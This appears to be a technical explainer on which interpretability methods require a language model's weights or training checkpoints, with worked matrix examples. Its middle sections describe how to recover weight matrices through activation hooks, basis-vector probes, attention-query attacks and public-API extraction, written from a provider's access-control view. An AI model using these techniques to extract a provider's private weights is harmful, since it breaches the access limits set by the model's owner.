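# Interpretability Methods That Need a Model's Weights or Training Checkpoints

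## Weights, activations, gradients and checkpoints

Interpretability research tries to explain a neural network's outputs by examining the computation that produced them. That computation is a long series of arithmetic operations, mostly multiplication by matrices (rectangular tables of numbers). The numbers in those matrices are the network's weights, or parameters. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The intermediate results of the computation are called activations, and they change with the input.

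Many interpretability methods use only activations. Others read the weight matrices, run the network with altered weights, compare the weights with checkpoints saved earlier in training, or train the network further. Outside researchers need to know what access a method requires because the company that owns a model can grant each kind separately. For example, it might let outsiders record activations without releasing the weights, or publish the final weights but not the earlier checkpoints.

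### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. The description below uses the notation of *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024), where every vector is a row of numbers.

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The embedding matrix $W_E$ has one row of $d$ numbers for each token in the vocabulary, and that row is the token's embedding. The embedding is the first state of the residual stream, a running vector at each token position that every layer adds its output to. This view goes back to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). It is useful because the last state is simply the sum of the embedding and every component's output.

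Each layer contains two blocks. The attention block carries information between positions, and it consists of several attention heads with four matrices apiece. For the token at position $i$, a head multiplies the residual vector by $W_Q$ to get a query. It multiplies the vectors at position $i$ and all earlier positions by $W_K$ to get keys. The dot product of the query with each key, after division by a constant, goes through a softmax, a function that turns scores into positive shares adding up to one. The share $a_{ij}$ sets how much position $i$ takes from position $j$. What it takes depends on the other two matrices:

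$$\text{head output at } i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O$$

The shares $a_{ij}$ are usually called "attention weights", but they are activations, since they change with every input. The head's weights are the four matrices, which act in pairs. The product $W_Q W_K^\top$, called the QK circuit, determines where the head attends, and $W_V W_O$, the OV circuit, determines what it copies onward. Anyone who has the matrices can compute both products without running the model.

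The second block, the MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called the feed-forward network), processes each position separately. The matrix $W_{in}$ expands the residual vector, a nonlinear function acts on each entry, and the matrix $W_{out}$ maps the result back to $d$ numbers. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the neuron activations.

Modern models normalise the vector before each block. LayerNorm, the older form, subtracts the mean of the entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. RMSNorm, which Llama 2 uses, skips the subtraction. The learned scale is a weight, and an analyst can fold it into the next matrix. But the divisor depends on the input, so the matrices alone do not determine how strongly a layer responds to a particular text.

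After the last layer, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the residual vector into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

### One token through a small layer

Take a single linear layer with two inputs and three outputs. It computes $z = xW$, and for one token the numbers are:

$$x = (2,\ 1), \qquad W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & -1 \\ 3 & 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad z = (5,\ 1,\ 0)$$

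The first output is $2 \times 1 + 1 \times 3 = 5$. The six entries of $W$ are weights. The two entries of $x$ and the three entries of $z$ are activations. A different token would change all five activations but not $W$.

Computing the gradients requires a loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. Suppose the right output was $y = (4, 1, 2)$ and the loss is half the squared distance between $z$ and $y$, which comes to 2.5. The loss then changes with each output at the rate $\delta = z - y = (1, 0, -2)$. Two further gradients are computed from $\delta$, which is called the backward signal.

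$$\text{activation gradient: } \frac{\partial L}{\partial x} = \delta W^\top = (3,\ -1)$$

$$\text{weight gradient: } \frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = x^\top \delta = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 & -4 \\ 1 & 0 & -2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The activation gradient gives the effect of a small change to the input. For example, raising the input's first entry from 2 to 2.01 raises the loss by about 0.03. The weight gradient gives the same kind of information for each of the six weights. It is the outer product of $x$ and $\delta$, so the entry in row $j$ and column $k$ is the $j$th entry of $x$ times the $k$th entry of $\delta$. *Detailed Derivation of The Backpropagation Algorithm* (Alasmary, 2026) derives the same form step by step for a three-layer network with nonlinear functions between the layers.

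So a weight gradient has the shape of the weight matrix without being the weight matrix, and it can leave the weights wide open. Replace $W$ with

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the same token still produces $(5, 1, 0)$. The backward signal is the same, and so is the weight gradient, entry for entry. Someone who received only that gradient could not tell the two layers apart. The activation gradient does differ, at $(2, 1)$ instead of $(3, -1)$, because its formula contains $W$. Two inputs that are not multiples of each other, together with their outputs, would pin down all six weights of this layer, which is a first hint that reading activations and holding weights are less cleanly separate than they look.

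In a deep network, the backward signal at one layer has already passed through the weights of every later layer. *Backward Lens* (Katz, Belinkov and colleagues, 2024) shows this for transformers, where the signal at a layer is the next layer's signal multiplied by the next layer's transposed weight matrix. Computing a gradient therefore requires access to the weights, though someone without that access can still receive the result.

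Katz and colleagues also prove that the gradient of a weight matrix has rank at most $n$ for a prompt of $n$ tokens, because it is a sum of $n$ outer products, one per token. The rank of a matrix is the number of linearly independent rows it has. A 20-token prompt therefore produces a gradient with at most 20 independent directions, even if the matrix has thousands of rows.

### Training, checkpoints and adapters

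Training repeats one small move: compute the weight gradient on some data, then shift the weights a little way against it. With a step size of 0.1, the layer above becomes

$$W - 0.1\, x^\top \delta = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0 & -0.6 \\ 2.9 & 1 & 2.2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The output for the same token moves from $(5, 1, 0)$ to $(4.5, 1, 1)$, and the loss falls from 2.5 to 0.625. Each column of the weight change is a multiple of the input $x$. Katz and colleagues call this the "imprint" in a transformer's MLP, where an update adds copies of the incoming activations to the first matrix or subtracts them from it. The change to the second matrix shifts the block's output towards the token the model should have predicted.

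A language model goes through a very large number of such steps, and a checkpoint is a copy of all the weights that the developer saves at one of them. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026), for example, uses 27 checkpoints for Pythia, a family of models built for research, from step 0, when the weights are still random, to step 143,000. Eleven of them fall within the first 512 steps. For the main pretraining stage of the newer Olmo 3, it uses 21 checkpoints, the last at step 1,413,814.

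Olmo 3 also shows how many stages of training a model now goes through. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, midtraining on 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics and code, and a stage that extends the length of text the model can handle. In post-training, the model learns to imitate example answers, then trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and then goes through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, the whole run took about 56 days on 1,024 GPUs, at a cost the paper puts at $2.75 million. The final weights do not contain the earlier ones, so an outsider who lacks a checkpoint would need the training data and would have to pay for a similar run.

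Fine-tuning means taking a trained checkpoint and training it further, usually on much less data and for a narrower purpose. Full fine-tuning changes every weight. *LoRA* (2021) introduced a cheaper way, low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original matrix and trains a small addition to it:

$$z = xW + xAB$$

Here $A$ is tall and thin and $B$ is short and wide, so their product has the same shape as $W$ but a low rank. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 entries, full fine-tuning adjusts 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-8 adapter has 65,536. On GPT-3, *LoRA* reports up to 10,000 times fewer trainable parameters. *BaLoRA* (2026) describes the usual method, in which $B$ starts at zero so that the adapter has no effect at first, and after training the developer can merge $AB$ into $W$ so that running the model takes no extra computation. A rank-one adapter could represent the weight change from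 the single training step above, with $A$ the column $(2, 1)$ and $B$ the row $(-0.1, 0, 0.2)$.

An adapter can be stored separately from the model, which matters for access because a company can train one on a customer's data, or even give the customer the file, without sharing $W$. The file contains only a difference from weights that the customer has never seen.

### What an outsider can receive

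Four kinds of access recur in this field, and the two-by-three layer makes them concrete.

| What the outsider receives | In the two-by-three layer |
|---|---|
| Outputs | $z$, or only which of its entries is largest |
| Activation read and write access | $x$ and $z$, and the freedom to replace $x$ with another vector mid-run |
| Final weights | The six entries of $W$ when training ends |
| Training history | Earlier versions of $W$, and the pairs of $x$ and $y$ that training used |

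Companies that sell access to closed models offer the first of these, and often only part of it. Customers get text, and some services add log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the most likely next tokens, but providers have been cutting back on this. According to *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 return them for up to 20 tokens at each position, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return them for at most 5, and only in some configurations. Google dropped them with Gemini 3.0 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude models have never had them. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists no support for them in GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September 2026. Some providers still offer them. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) finds that Alibaba's Qwen service documents up to five tokens for supported models.

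None of this includes anything from inside the network. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, know of no closed model whose provider shares internal states. This also limits research well outside interpretability. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents*, tested ways of predicting when an AI agent is about to click on the wrong part of a screen. They ran 27 methods on open-weight models but could run only eight on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

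Researchers can already read and write activations through a working service, for models whose weights are public. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues) describes the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which hosts models as large as Llama 3.1 405B. A researcher writes an experiment as code that might record one vector, swap in another and continue the run. The server executes the code during the model's computation and returns the values the researcher marked for saving, so the researcher never has to load the weights. A closed developer could run the same kind of service, so the obstacle isn't mainly technical. But the software also supports reading gradients and parameters, and a developer who wanted to keep the weights private would have to block some requests and consider others carefully.

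Anyone with the final weights also has the first two kinds of access, because they can run the model and record its outputs, its activations and both kinds of gradient. The final weights do not include the training history, though calling a release "open" often obscures this. Ettinger and colleagues distinguish open-weight models, whose final weights anyone can download, from fully open releases, which add the data, the code and the intermediate checkpoints. They give the example of Qwen 3 32B, a strong open-weight model whose developer did not release even the base version from before post-training. A researcher can examine every weight of Qwen 3 32B but cannot see which ones post-training changed. Michaelov and colleagues rate closed models as insufficient for research on internal mechanisms and open-weight models as sufficient only "sometimes", because some questions also need data or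 training code.

Few model releases are fully open. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) required closely spaced checkpoints from fairly large models, and used OLMo-2, OLMo-3, two models from the LLM360 project, and Pythia. For the more recent Instella-MoE, which has 16 billion parameters, *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) announces checkpoints from every major training stage, along with the data mixtures and code. One checkpoint per stage is enough to compare a model before and after fine-tuning, but studying a mechanism that forms within a few thousand steps of pretraining requires more closely spaced checkpoints.

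Researchers who cannot access a closed model's internals can study an open model instead, but the findings may not carry over. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) tested how closely open models' behaviour matches that of closed ones on yes-or-no reading questions. It compared how strongly models leaned towards each answer, and how far the answers moved when it deleted one sentence at a time. Between open and closed models, the median $r^2$ (where 1 is perfect agreement) was 0.67 for the answers and 0.40 for the effect of the deletions. Models that gave similar answers often relied on different sentences. The closed models were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and a small Gemini model. The study had to leave out Claude and the GPT-5 family because their log-probabilities were not available.

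## How to test whether a method needs the weights

Researchers often say a method needs "white-box access", meaning access to a model's internals, without specifying which internals. A developer deciding what access to grant needs to know. One way to test whether a method needs the weights is to list everything it does to the model, identify the operations that read or change the weights, and try to replace each with one that doesn't.

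### Listing the operations

There are four questions to ask of each operation:

- Does it read a weight matrix? Multiplying $W_Q$ by $W_K^\top$ to get a head's QK circuit does.
- Does it run the model at altered weights? An example is adding small random numbers to a layer's weights and measuring how much the loss rises.
- Does it use an earlier checkpoint?
- Does it produce a newly trained model?

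If the answer is no every time, the method needs only access to activations, and perhaps gradients. A linear probe, for instance, is a simple classifier fitted to recorded activations. The researcher's code doesn't reliably show whether a method needs the weights, because nearly all research code loads them to run the model.

In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) examined how Pythia-1B matches brackets. Their study is good practice for this test because it combines several kinds of operation. They removed attention heads and MLPs to see which mattered, ran the model with slightly altered weights in one component at a time, and repeated the measurements at all 154 published checkpoints.

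Ji and colleagues removed a component by setting its output weights to zero. This counts as running the model at altered weights, but the removal doesn't require access to them. Its only effect is that the component adds nothing to the residual stream, so a researcher with write access to activations could get the same result by replacing the component's output with zeros.

### Recovering a matrix from its inputs and outputs

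Suppose a method reads a matrix $W$, and the API won't return parameters but does let the researcher set a linear layer's input and read its output. The researcher can then feed in basis vectors, which have a one in one place and zeros everywhere else. For the two-by-three layer of the previous section:

$$(1,\ 0)\,W = (1,\ 0,\ -1), \qquad (0,\ 1)\,W = (3,\ 1,\ 2)$$

Two probes return the two rows of $W$, which contain all six weights. In papers that write vectors as columns, the same probes return the matrix's columns instead. If the layer also adds a constant vector, or bias, a third probe with an input of zeros returns it.

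Recovering a square matrix of width 4,096 takes 4,096 probes, which return 16.8 million numbers. A linear layer processes each token position separately, so the researcher could run all the probes at once by putting a different basis vector at each position of a single 4,096-token prompt. If the API allowed writes at every layer during that run, the researcher could recover the matrices of all the layers together. The MLP's second matrix has a wider input and would need more probes.

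Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' NNsight software gives this kind of access by letting users read and write the input and output of every module in the network. That does no harm on NDIF, where the weights are already public. A closed developer who copied the design and blocked only direct requests for parameters would still let users recover the weights. Limiting the number of requests wouldn't help much. Limiting the data returned would help more, because a 16-bit copy of that one matrix takes up about 34 megabytes however few requests it takes to get it.

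Write access makes this easy, but read access can be enough if the recorded inputs cover every direction, which they may not. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, built a toy network of width 64 whose inputs varied in only eight directions. That left 1,792 of the matrix's 2,048 parameters undetermined. Those parameters had no effect on any output Khilar could observe, but a method that reads the matrix directly would give different results depending on their values. In a real model, a prompt that nobody tried might make such parameters affect the output.

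### What gets in the way

A provider might allow hooks (points where a researcher's code can read or replace a vector) only on the residual stream, before and after a whole block. Subtracting the block's input from its output gives the block's contribution. But the block computes this contribution with a normalisation step and a nonlinear function, so feeding in basis vectors no longer returns clean rows of a weight matrix.

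Normalisation alone is a small obstacle. RMSNorm divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries, which the researcher can calculate because they chose the vector. The input $(1, 0)$ becomes about $(1.41, 0)$, so the layer returns about 1.41 times its first row. RMSNorm's learned scale stays multiplied into the matrix that the researcher recovers.

LayerNorm's subtraction of the mean removes one direction from the layer's input. If a layer has two inputs, LayerNorm turns every vector with unequal entries into $(1, -1)$ or $(-1, 1)$, ignoring the learned scale and shift, so the researcher can observe only the difference between the two rows, $(-2, -1, -3)$. At width 4,096, only one direction in 4,096 is lost, and the layer never receives anything in that direction during normal use.

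The nonlinear function in an MLP is a bigger problem. Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Learning Attention with Queries*, point out that recovering even a network with one hidden layer from queries is much harder than recovering an attention head. Most efficient, provable methods either produce only an approximate copy or assume that the network has some convenient structure.

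Attention gives away more. With only one token in the context, there is only one score for the softmax to work on, so the token gets a share of 1 and the output of the attention block is

$$\sum_h x\, W_V^{(h)} W_O^{(h)}$$

where $h$ runs over the heads. As many probes as the model is wide will recover this map. But it is the sum of all the heads' OV circuits, and no one-token input can separate them.

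Learning about the QK circuit takes at least two tokens. If the API returns attention patterns, the logarithm of the ratio between two tokens' shares of attention is the difference between their scores. This fixes the scores only up to a constant across keys. For example, scores of 3, 1 and 0 produce the same pattern as scores of 13, 11 and 10. A researcher who can choose the tokens' vectors can still recover the QK matrix, because for a fixed query the difference between two keys' scores depends only on the difference between the two tokens' vectors. Pairs of tokens that differ by one basis vector reveal the matrix entry by entry. Anything that adds the same amount to every key's score, such as a bias in the keys, stays hidden, but it doesn't affect the attention pattern because the softmax cancels it.

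Bhattamishra and colleagues prove that a researcher can recover a single head's weights without seeing its attention pattern. Their model has no position encoding and returns a single number per query. In a two-token context, the output lies between the two tokens' values, and its position shows how attention is divided between them. If the output lies 73% of the way from the second token's value to the first's, the attention scores differ by $\ln(0.73/0.27)$, or about 1. For width $d$, it takes $d$ queries to recover the value map and $d^2$ more to recover the QK matrix. If the QK matrix has a low rank $r$, a number of queries proportional to $rd$ is enough to recover it. With a rank of 128 and a width of 4,096, $rd$ is about 524,000, compared with 16.8 million for $d^2$.

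*Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (Kim and Kim, 2026) extends this to several heads. The method places one altered token beside a growing number of copies of another token. The altered token's influence fades at a different rate in each head, which is enough to separate the heads. For $H$ heads the method takes $4Hd^2 - 2H + 1$ queries, or about 2.1 billion for 32 heads at width 4,096. It recovers only the merged products, not the separate query, key and value matrices, because different matrices with the same products give identical outputs. It also recovers two heads with the same QK matrix as a single head.

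Low precision hinders recovery more than the number of queries does. With outputs accurate to 180 digits, Kim and Kim recovered every head in every run. They then rounded the outputs to the standard 64-bit format, which keeps about 16 digits. Recovery worked in 99 of 100 runs for two heads at width 3, in one of 100 for four heads, and in none for eight. Large language models usually compute in 16 bits or fewer, so this method isn't currently realistic for them.

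Low precision barely affects direct probes of a linear layer, since a basis vector multiplies one row by one and all the others by zero. If the provider adds random errors to the output, the researcher can feed in 1,000 times the basis vector and divide the result by 1,000, which shrinks the errors by the same factor. This wouldn't work if the input were normalised before the layer, because that would undo the scaling. For the single attention head, Bhattamishra and colleagues prove that recovery still works with small errors, but the tolerable error shrinks as the model gets wider. Where a provider places the hooks therefore matters far more than noise or rate limits.

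### Partial recovery from public APIs

Closed models offer no such hooks, but Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models from ordinary API outputs for under $20, with OpenAI's permission. This layer is the unembedding matrix, which acts as a linear layer. They recovered it only up to a change of coordinates, because rotating the matrix and the hidden vectors in ways that cancel out leaves the logits unchanged.

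OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), providers restricted log-probabilities and logit bias, a setting that let customers make chosen tokens more or less likely. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) adds that the major models no longer accept the specific queries used for the recovery.

Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover more than one layer, because the layers below are nonlinear. Khilar argues that a cleverer algorithm wouldn't help, since below the last layer many different sets of weights produce identical outputs. For example, adding two neurons that always cancel each other out changes an MLP's weights but not its outputs. Khilar demonstrates this only in toy networks, and leaves open whether one could prove a general impossibility result for realistic models.

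### Imitating a weight change with an activation patch

For operations that run the model at altered weights, the natural substitute is to leave the weights alone and change an activation. Ji and colleagues state that for a single component, meaning one head or one MLP, this can be exact. Let $o(x; u)$ be the component's output on input $x$ when its weights have moved by $u$. The patch is

$$\Delta o(x; u) = o(x; u) - o(x; 0)$$

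The researcher runs the model with its original weights and adds $\Delta o$ to the component's output at every position. This gives the same predictions as altering the weights, because the component affects the rest of the network only through its output. Ji and colleagues checked this on one MLP and one head in Pythia-1B. The log-probabilities matched exactly for the MLP and to within about 0.00002 for the head, a difference they attributed to floating-point arithmetic.

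The training step in the previous section moved the layer's output for the token $(2, 1)$ by $(-0.5, 0, 1)$, and adding that vector to the original output has the same effect. But the same weight change moves the output for the token $(1, 0)$ by $(-0.2, 0, 0.4)$, so the added vector has to vary with the input. Activation steering, in its simplest form, can't reproduce this because it adds the same vector to every token's output. In general, according to *Why Steering Works* (2026), fine-tuning a layer changes its matrix and its bias, while steering changes only the bias.

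The difficulty is in computing the patch. For a linear layer, the patch is $x$ times the weight change, so a researcher who chose the change and can read $x$ needs nothing else. Attention heads and MLPs are nonlinear. Suppose a weight change lowers a neuron's input by 0.5, and the neuron applies ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero. If the input was 5, the output falls by 0.5. If it was 0.2, the output falls by 0.2, and if it was −1, the output doesn't change. Which case applies depends on the original weights, so computing the patch requires running the component with the altered weights.

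An approximation doesn't avoid this. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, worked out how small weight changes affect the gated MLP that Llama, Gemma and Qwen use. In their notation vectors are columns, $h$ is the input, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The MLP computes $W_d\,(\phi(W_g h) \odot W_u h)$, where $\phi$ is a nonlinear function. To first order, its output changes by

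$$(\Delta W_d)\,m + W_d\big[(\phi'(a_g) \odot a_u) \odot (\Delta W_g\, h) + \phi(a_g) \odot (\Delta W_u\, h)\big]$$

Here $a_g = W_g h$, $a_u = W_u h$ and $m = \phi(a_g) \odot a_u$. The formula uses the original $W_d$ directly, and the original $W_g$ and $W_u$ through $a_g$ and $a_u$. It also holds only for small changes.

Finer hooks can avoid this problem. A researcher who can write to the output of each linear layer inside the MLP can add the effect of the weight change there and let the host's run compute the nonlinear part. But access to the input and output of each linear layer also lets the researcher recover the matrices, so this arrangement doesn't protect the provider's weights.

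Imitating the behaviour of a fine-tuned model is much easier. Adila and colleagues trained input-dependent shifts to the activations after each block, and came within 0.2% to 0.9% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning on average, while training 0.04% as many parameters. That may be enough for a customer, but it doesn't help a researcher who wants to know how the loss responds to a particular weight change, because the shifts match the accuracy of fine-tuning, not a given change to the weights.

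### Having the holder run the computation

The last substitute is to have whoever holds the weights run the analysis, as NDIF does for activation experiments. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built their software to express weight updates and training loops as well, so in principle a researcher could have a weight matrix read, altered or trained further without downloading it.

This makes it possible to separate three claims that "needs the weights" can stand for.

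| Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| The method needs information in the weights | The same result from activations or outputs that leave the weights undetermined |
| The method needs computation at changed weights | An activation patch that nobody has to run the changed component to compute |
| The researcher needs to hold a copy | A holder who runs the analysis and returns the result |

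A method that needs the information in $W$ still needs it when a researcher can recover $W$ by probing with basis vectors, so the recovery doesn't refute the first claim. The probes only show that the researcher can get $W$ without downloading it, and that the provider has released the matrix, intentionally or not. Someone who has the weights could compute a QK circuit, which requires information in the weights but no changes to them, or measure the loss at nearby weight settings, which requires running the model with changed weights.

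Probably no computation has to run on the researcher's own machine. Researchers want a copy of the weights for practical reasons, such as not wanting the developer to see what they are looking for, or not knowing in advance which analysis they will run next. Whoever holds the weights has to check what each job returns, because returning a whole weight matrix amounts to releasing it.

### Why queries cannot recover earlier checkpoints

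Queries to a final model can at best reveal its final weights, and even a full copy of those doesn't determine what the weights were before. In the previous section, one training step took the two-by-three layer to

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0 & -0.6 \\ 2.9 & 1 & 2.2 \end{pmatrix}$$

A layer with different starting weights can end up with exactly the same final weights. For example, a layer could start with rows $(1, 0, -0.2)$ and $(2.9, 1, 2.2)$ and train for one step of size 0.1 on the token $(1, 0)$, with the correct output $(-1, 0, -4.2)$. The backward signal is $(2, 0, 4)$, so the first row moves by $(-0.2, 0, -0.4)$, and the result is the matrix above. The two trained layers respond identically to every input, so no experiment on the final layer can show which training history produced it.

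Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, recovered the original weights of models, including the language model Mistral 7B, from the weights of several versions fine-tuned from the same base with LoRA. Each version is the base plus its own low-rank change. Their method uses the average of the versions as a first estimate of the base. It then finds the low-rank matrix that best accounts for each version's difference from the estimate, subtracts it from that version, averages the results to get a better estimate, and repeats. Five fine-tuned versions were enough to recover an image classifier almost perfectly. The method needs several versions because, with only one, any low-rank change could have been the true one.

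Researchers who have the weights from before and after fine-tuning sometimes fill in the middle. Because developers rarely release the real intermediate checkpoints, *WARP* (2026) constructs "pseudo-checkpoints" by mixing the two endpoints:

$$\tilde\theta = (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{ref}}$$

Here $\theta_{\text{base}}$ and $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ are the weights before and after training, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1. The interpolated weights stand in for the path that training took. Real training seldom follows a straight line, so a mechanism that formed partway through and later disappeared may not appear anywhere on that line. Finding it may require the real checkpoints, which are available only from someone who saved them.

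## Reading attention heads from their weight matrices

Researchers interpret an attention head's QK and OV circuits by converting them into two tables, each with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The QK table gives the attention score between each pair of tokens. The OV table gives the change in each next-token logit when the head attends to a given token.

Researchers need the conversion because individual entries of the raw matrices mean nothing on their own. Rotating the residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, leaves the model's outputs unchanged, so its axes are arbitrary. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compared nine copies of Pythia-70m trained from different random starting points and found that their residual streams differ by what amounts to a random rotation. The conversion solves this problem because a table indexed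 by tokens doesn't change when the residual stream rotates.

### From four matrices to two tables

The first step is to fold in the normalisation's learned scale, $g$. With RMSNorm, a head computes its query as

$$q = \frac{x}{\mathrm{rms}(x)}\,\mathrm{diag}(g)\,W_Q$$

The analyst replaces $W_Q$ with $\mathrm{diag}(g)\,W_Q$, which multiplies each row by its entry in $g$, and does the same for $W_K$ and $W_V$. The analyst also folds the scale of the model's final normalisation into $W_U$. LayerNorm's mean subtraction is a fixed linear operation, so it can be folded into the weights too.

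The divisor $\mathrm{rms}(x)$ remains, a single positive number at each position. It changes the size of what the head copies from any one token but not the direction. When the head attends to several tokens, their separate divisors also change how much each token contributes relative to the others. Anthropic treated the divisor as a variable weighting, which makes it hard to compare paths that pass through different layers. For a model's first attention layer, normalising every row of the embedding matrix beforehand is an exact fix. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) avoided the problem by studying models converted to work without LayerNorm.

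Next come the products $W_Q W_K^\top$ and $W_V W_O$. Many recent models need an extra step because they use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. The score then depends on the offset $\tau$, the distance between the two tokens. As Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, set out, each offset has its own QK matrix. With vectors as rows it is

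$$W_{QK,\tau} = W_Q\, R_\tau\, W_K^\top$$

The architecture fixes the rotation $R_\tau$, so computing it requires no further access. Finally, the embedding and unembedding matrices turn both products into token tables:

$$T_{QK} = W_E\, W_{QK,\tau}\, W_E^\top, \qquad T_{OV} = W_E\, W_V W_O\, W_U$$

### A four-token head

Take a model of width 3 whose vocabulary is "Ann", "Bob", "dear" and a comma, in that order. Its unembedding is the transpose of its embedding, and one head has these matrices, with all constants already folded in:

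$$W_E = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\\0&0&-1 \end{pmatrix},\quad W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0\\0&0\\2&0 \end{pmatrix},\quad W_K = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0\\1&0\\0&0 \end{pmatrix},\quad W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0\\0&1\\0&0 \end{pmatrix},\quad W_O = \begin{pmatrix} 3&1&0\\1&3&0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Ignoring position, the QK table has the current token in the rows and the token it might attend to in the columns:

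| | Ann | Bob | dear | , |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Bob** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **dear** | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **,** | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

The OV table has the attended token in the rows and the predicted token in the columns:

| | Ann | Bob | dear | , |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann** | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Bob** | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **dear** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **,** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

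This is a copying head because, at "dear", it attends to names, and each name raises its own logit more than any other. On the text "Ann, dear", the attention scores are 2, 0 and 0, so "Ann" gets 79% of the attention. The head adds about 2.4 to the logit for "Ann" and 0.8 to the logit for "Bob".

If the model used RoPE and the rotation were 30 degrees per position, the score of 2 for a name $\tau$ tokens earlier would become $2\cos(30°\tau)$. The score would be 1.73 at a distance of one token, 1 at two tokens and 0 at three. It would then turn negative before rising back to 2 at 12 tokens.

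### Summarising billions of entries

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries. Researchers search for the largest entries, but they also want a number that shows whether a head copies.

Anthropic used the eigenvalues of $T_{OV}$ to test whether a head copies tokens. An eigenvector of $T_{OV}$ is a combination of tokens that the head maps to a multiple of itself, and the eigenvalue is that multiple. A positive eigenvalue means that attending to the combination raises its own logits. A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, so a strong excess of positive ones suggests copying. The usual summary is $\sum\lambda_i / \sum|\lambda_i|$, which runs from −1 to 1. The example has eigenvalues 4 (both names together), 2 (one name against the other), 0 and 0, so its ratio is 1. The calculation takes little compute because $T_{OV}$ has the same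 nonzero eigenvalues as the small matrix $W_O W_U W_E W_V$, which is 64 by 64 for a typical head.

Positive eigenvalues don't prove that a head copies. If the name rows of the OV table were $(-1, 3)$ and $(-2, 5)$, both eigenvalues would be positive, about 3.7 and 0.3, yet attending to "Ann" would lower "Ann" and raise "Bob". Anthropic warns of a similar problem with its own statistic and suggests also looking at the diagonal of the table, which shows each token's effect on itself.

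Singular value decomposition (SVD) breaks a matrix into a sum of simple parts. Each part maps one direction to another, with a strength given by its singular value. The QK circuit in the example has a single part, with singular value 2.83. It matches the direction of "dear" in the query with the direction the two names share in the key. A real head has as many parts as its head dimension, often 64 or 128.

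The remaining summary concerns pairs of heads. A later head can use an earlier head's output in its queries, its keys or its values, and Anthropic's composition score measures each possibility:

$$\frac{\lVert W_{OV}^{(1)} M \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{OV}^{(1)} \rVert_F\, \lVert M \rVert_F}$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries. $M$ is the later head's QK circuit for queries, the transpose of that circuit for keys, and the later head's OV circuit for values. If an earlier head had the OV circuit of the example and a later head had its QK circuit, the score would be 0.89 for keys and 0 for queries, because the earlier head writes names and the later head matches names only in its keys.

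Anthropic's first diagram of these scores contained an error because its software reordered the matrices in the product to save time. This reordering preserves eigenvalues but not Frobenius norms. The corrected diagram still showed the main connection, along with others missing from the first version.

Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, object to the score itself. It gives most weight to directions with large singular values, and it changes substantially when the analyst folds normalisation into the weights. Their alternative ignores size and compares only the subspaces that two heads write to and read from:

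$$\mathrm{PK} = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \cos^2\theta_i$$

The $\theta_i$ are the angles between the two subspaces, and $m$ is the head dimension. The score ranges from 0, when the subspaces are orthogonal, to $m$, when they coincide.

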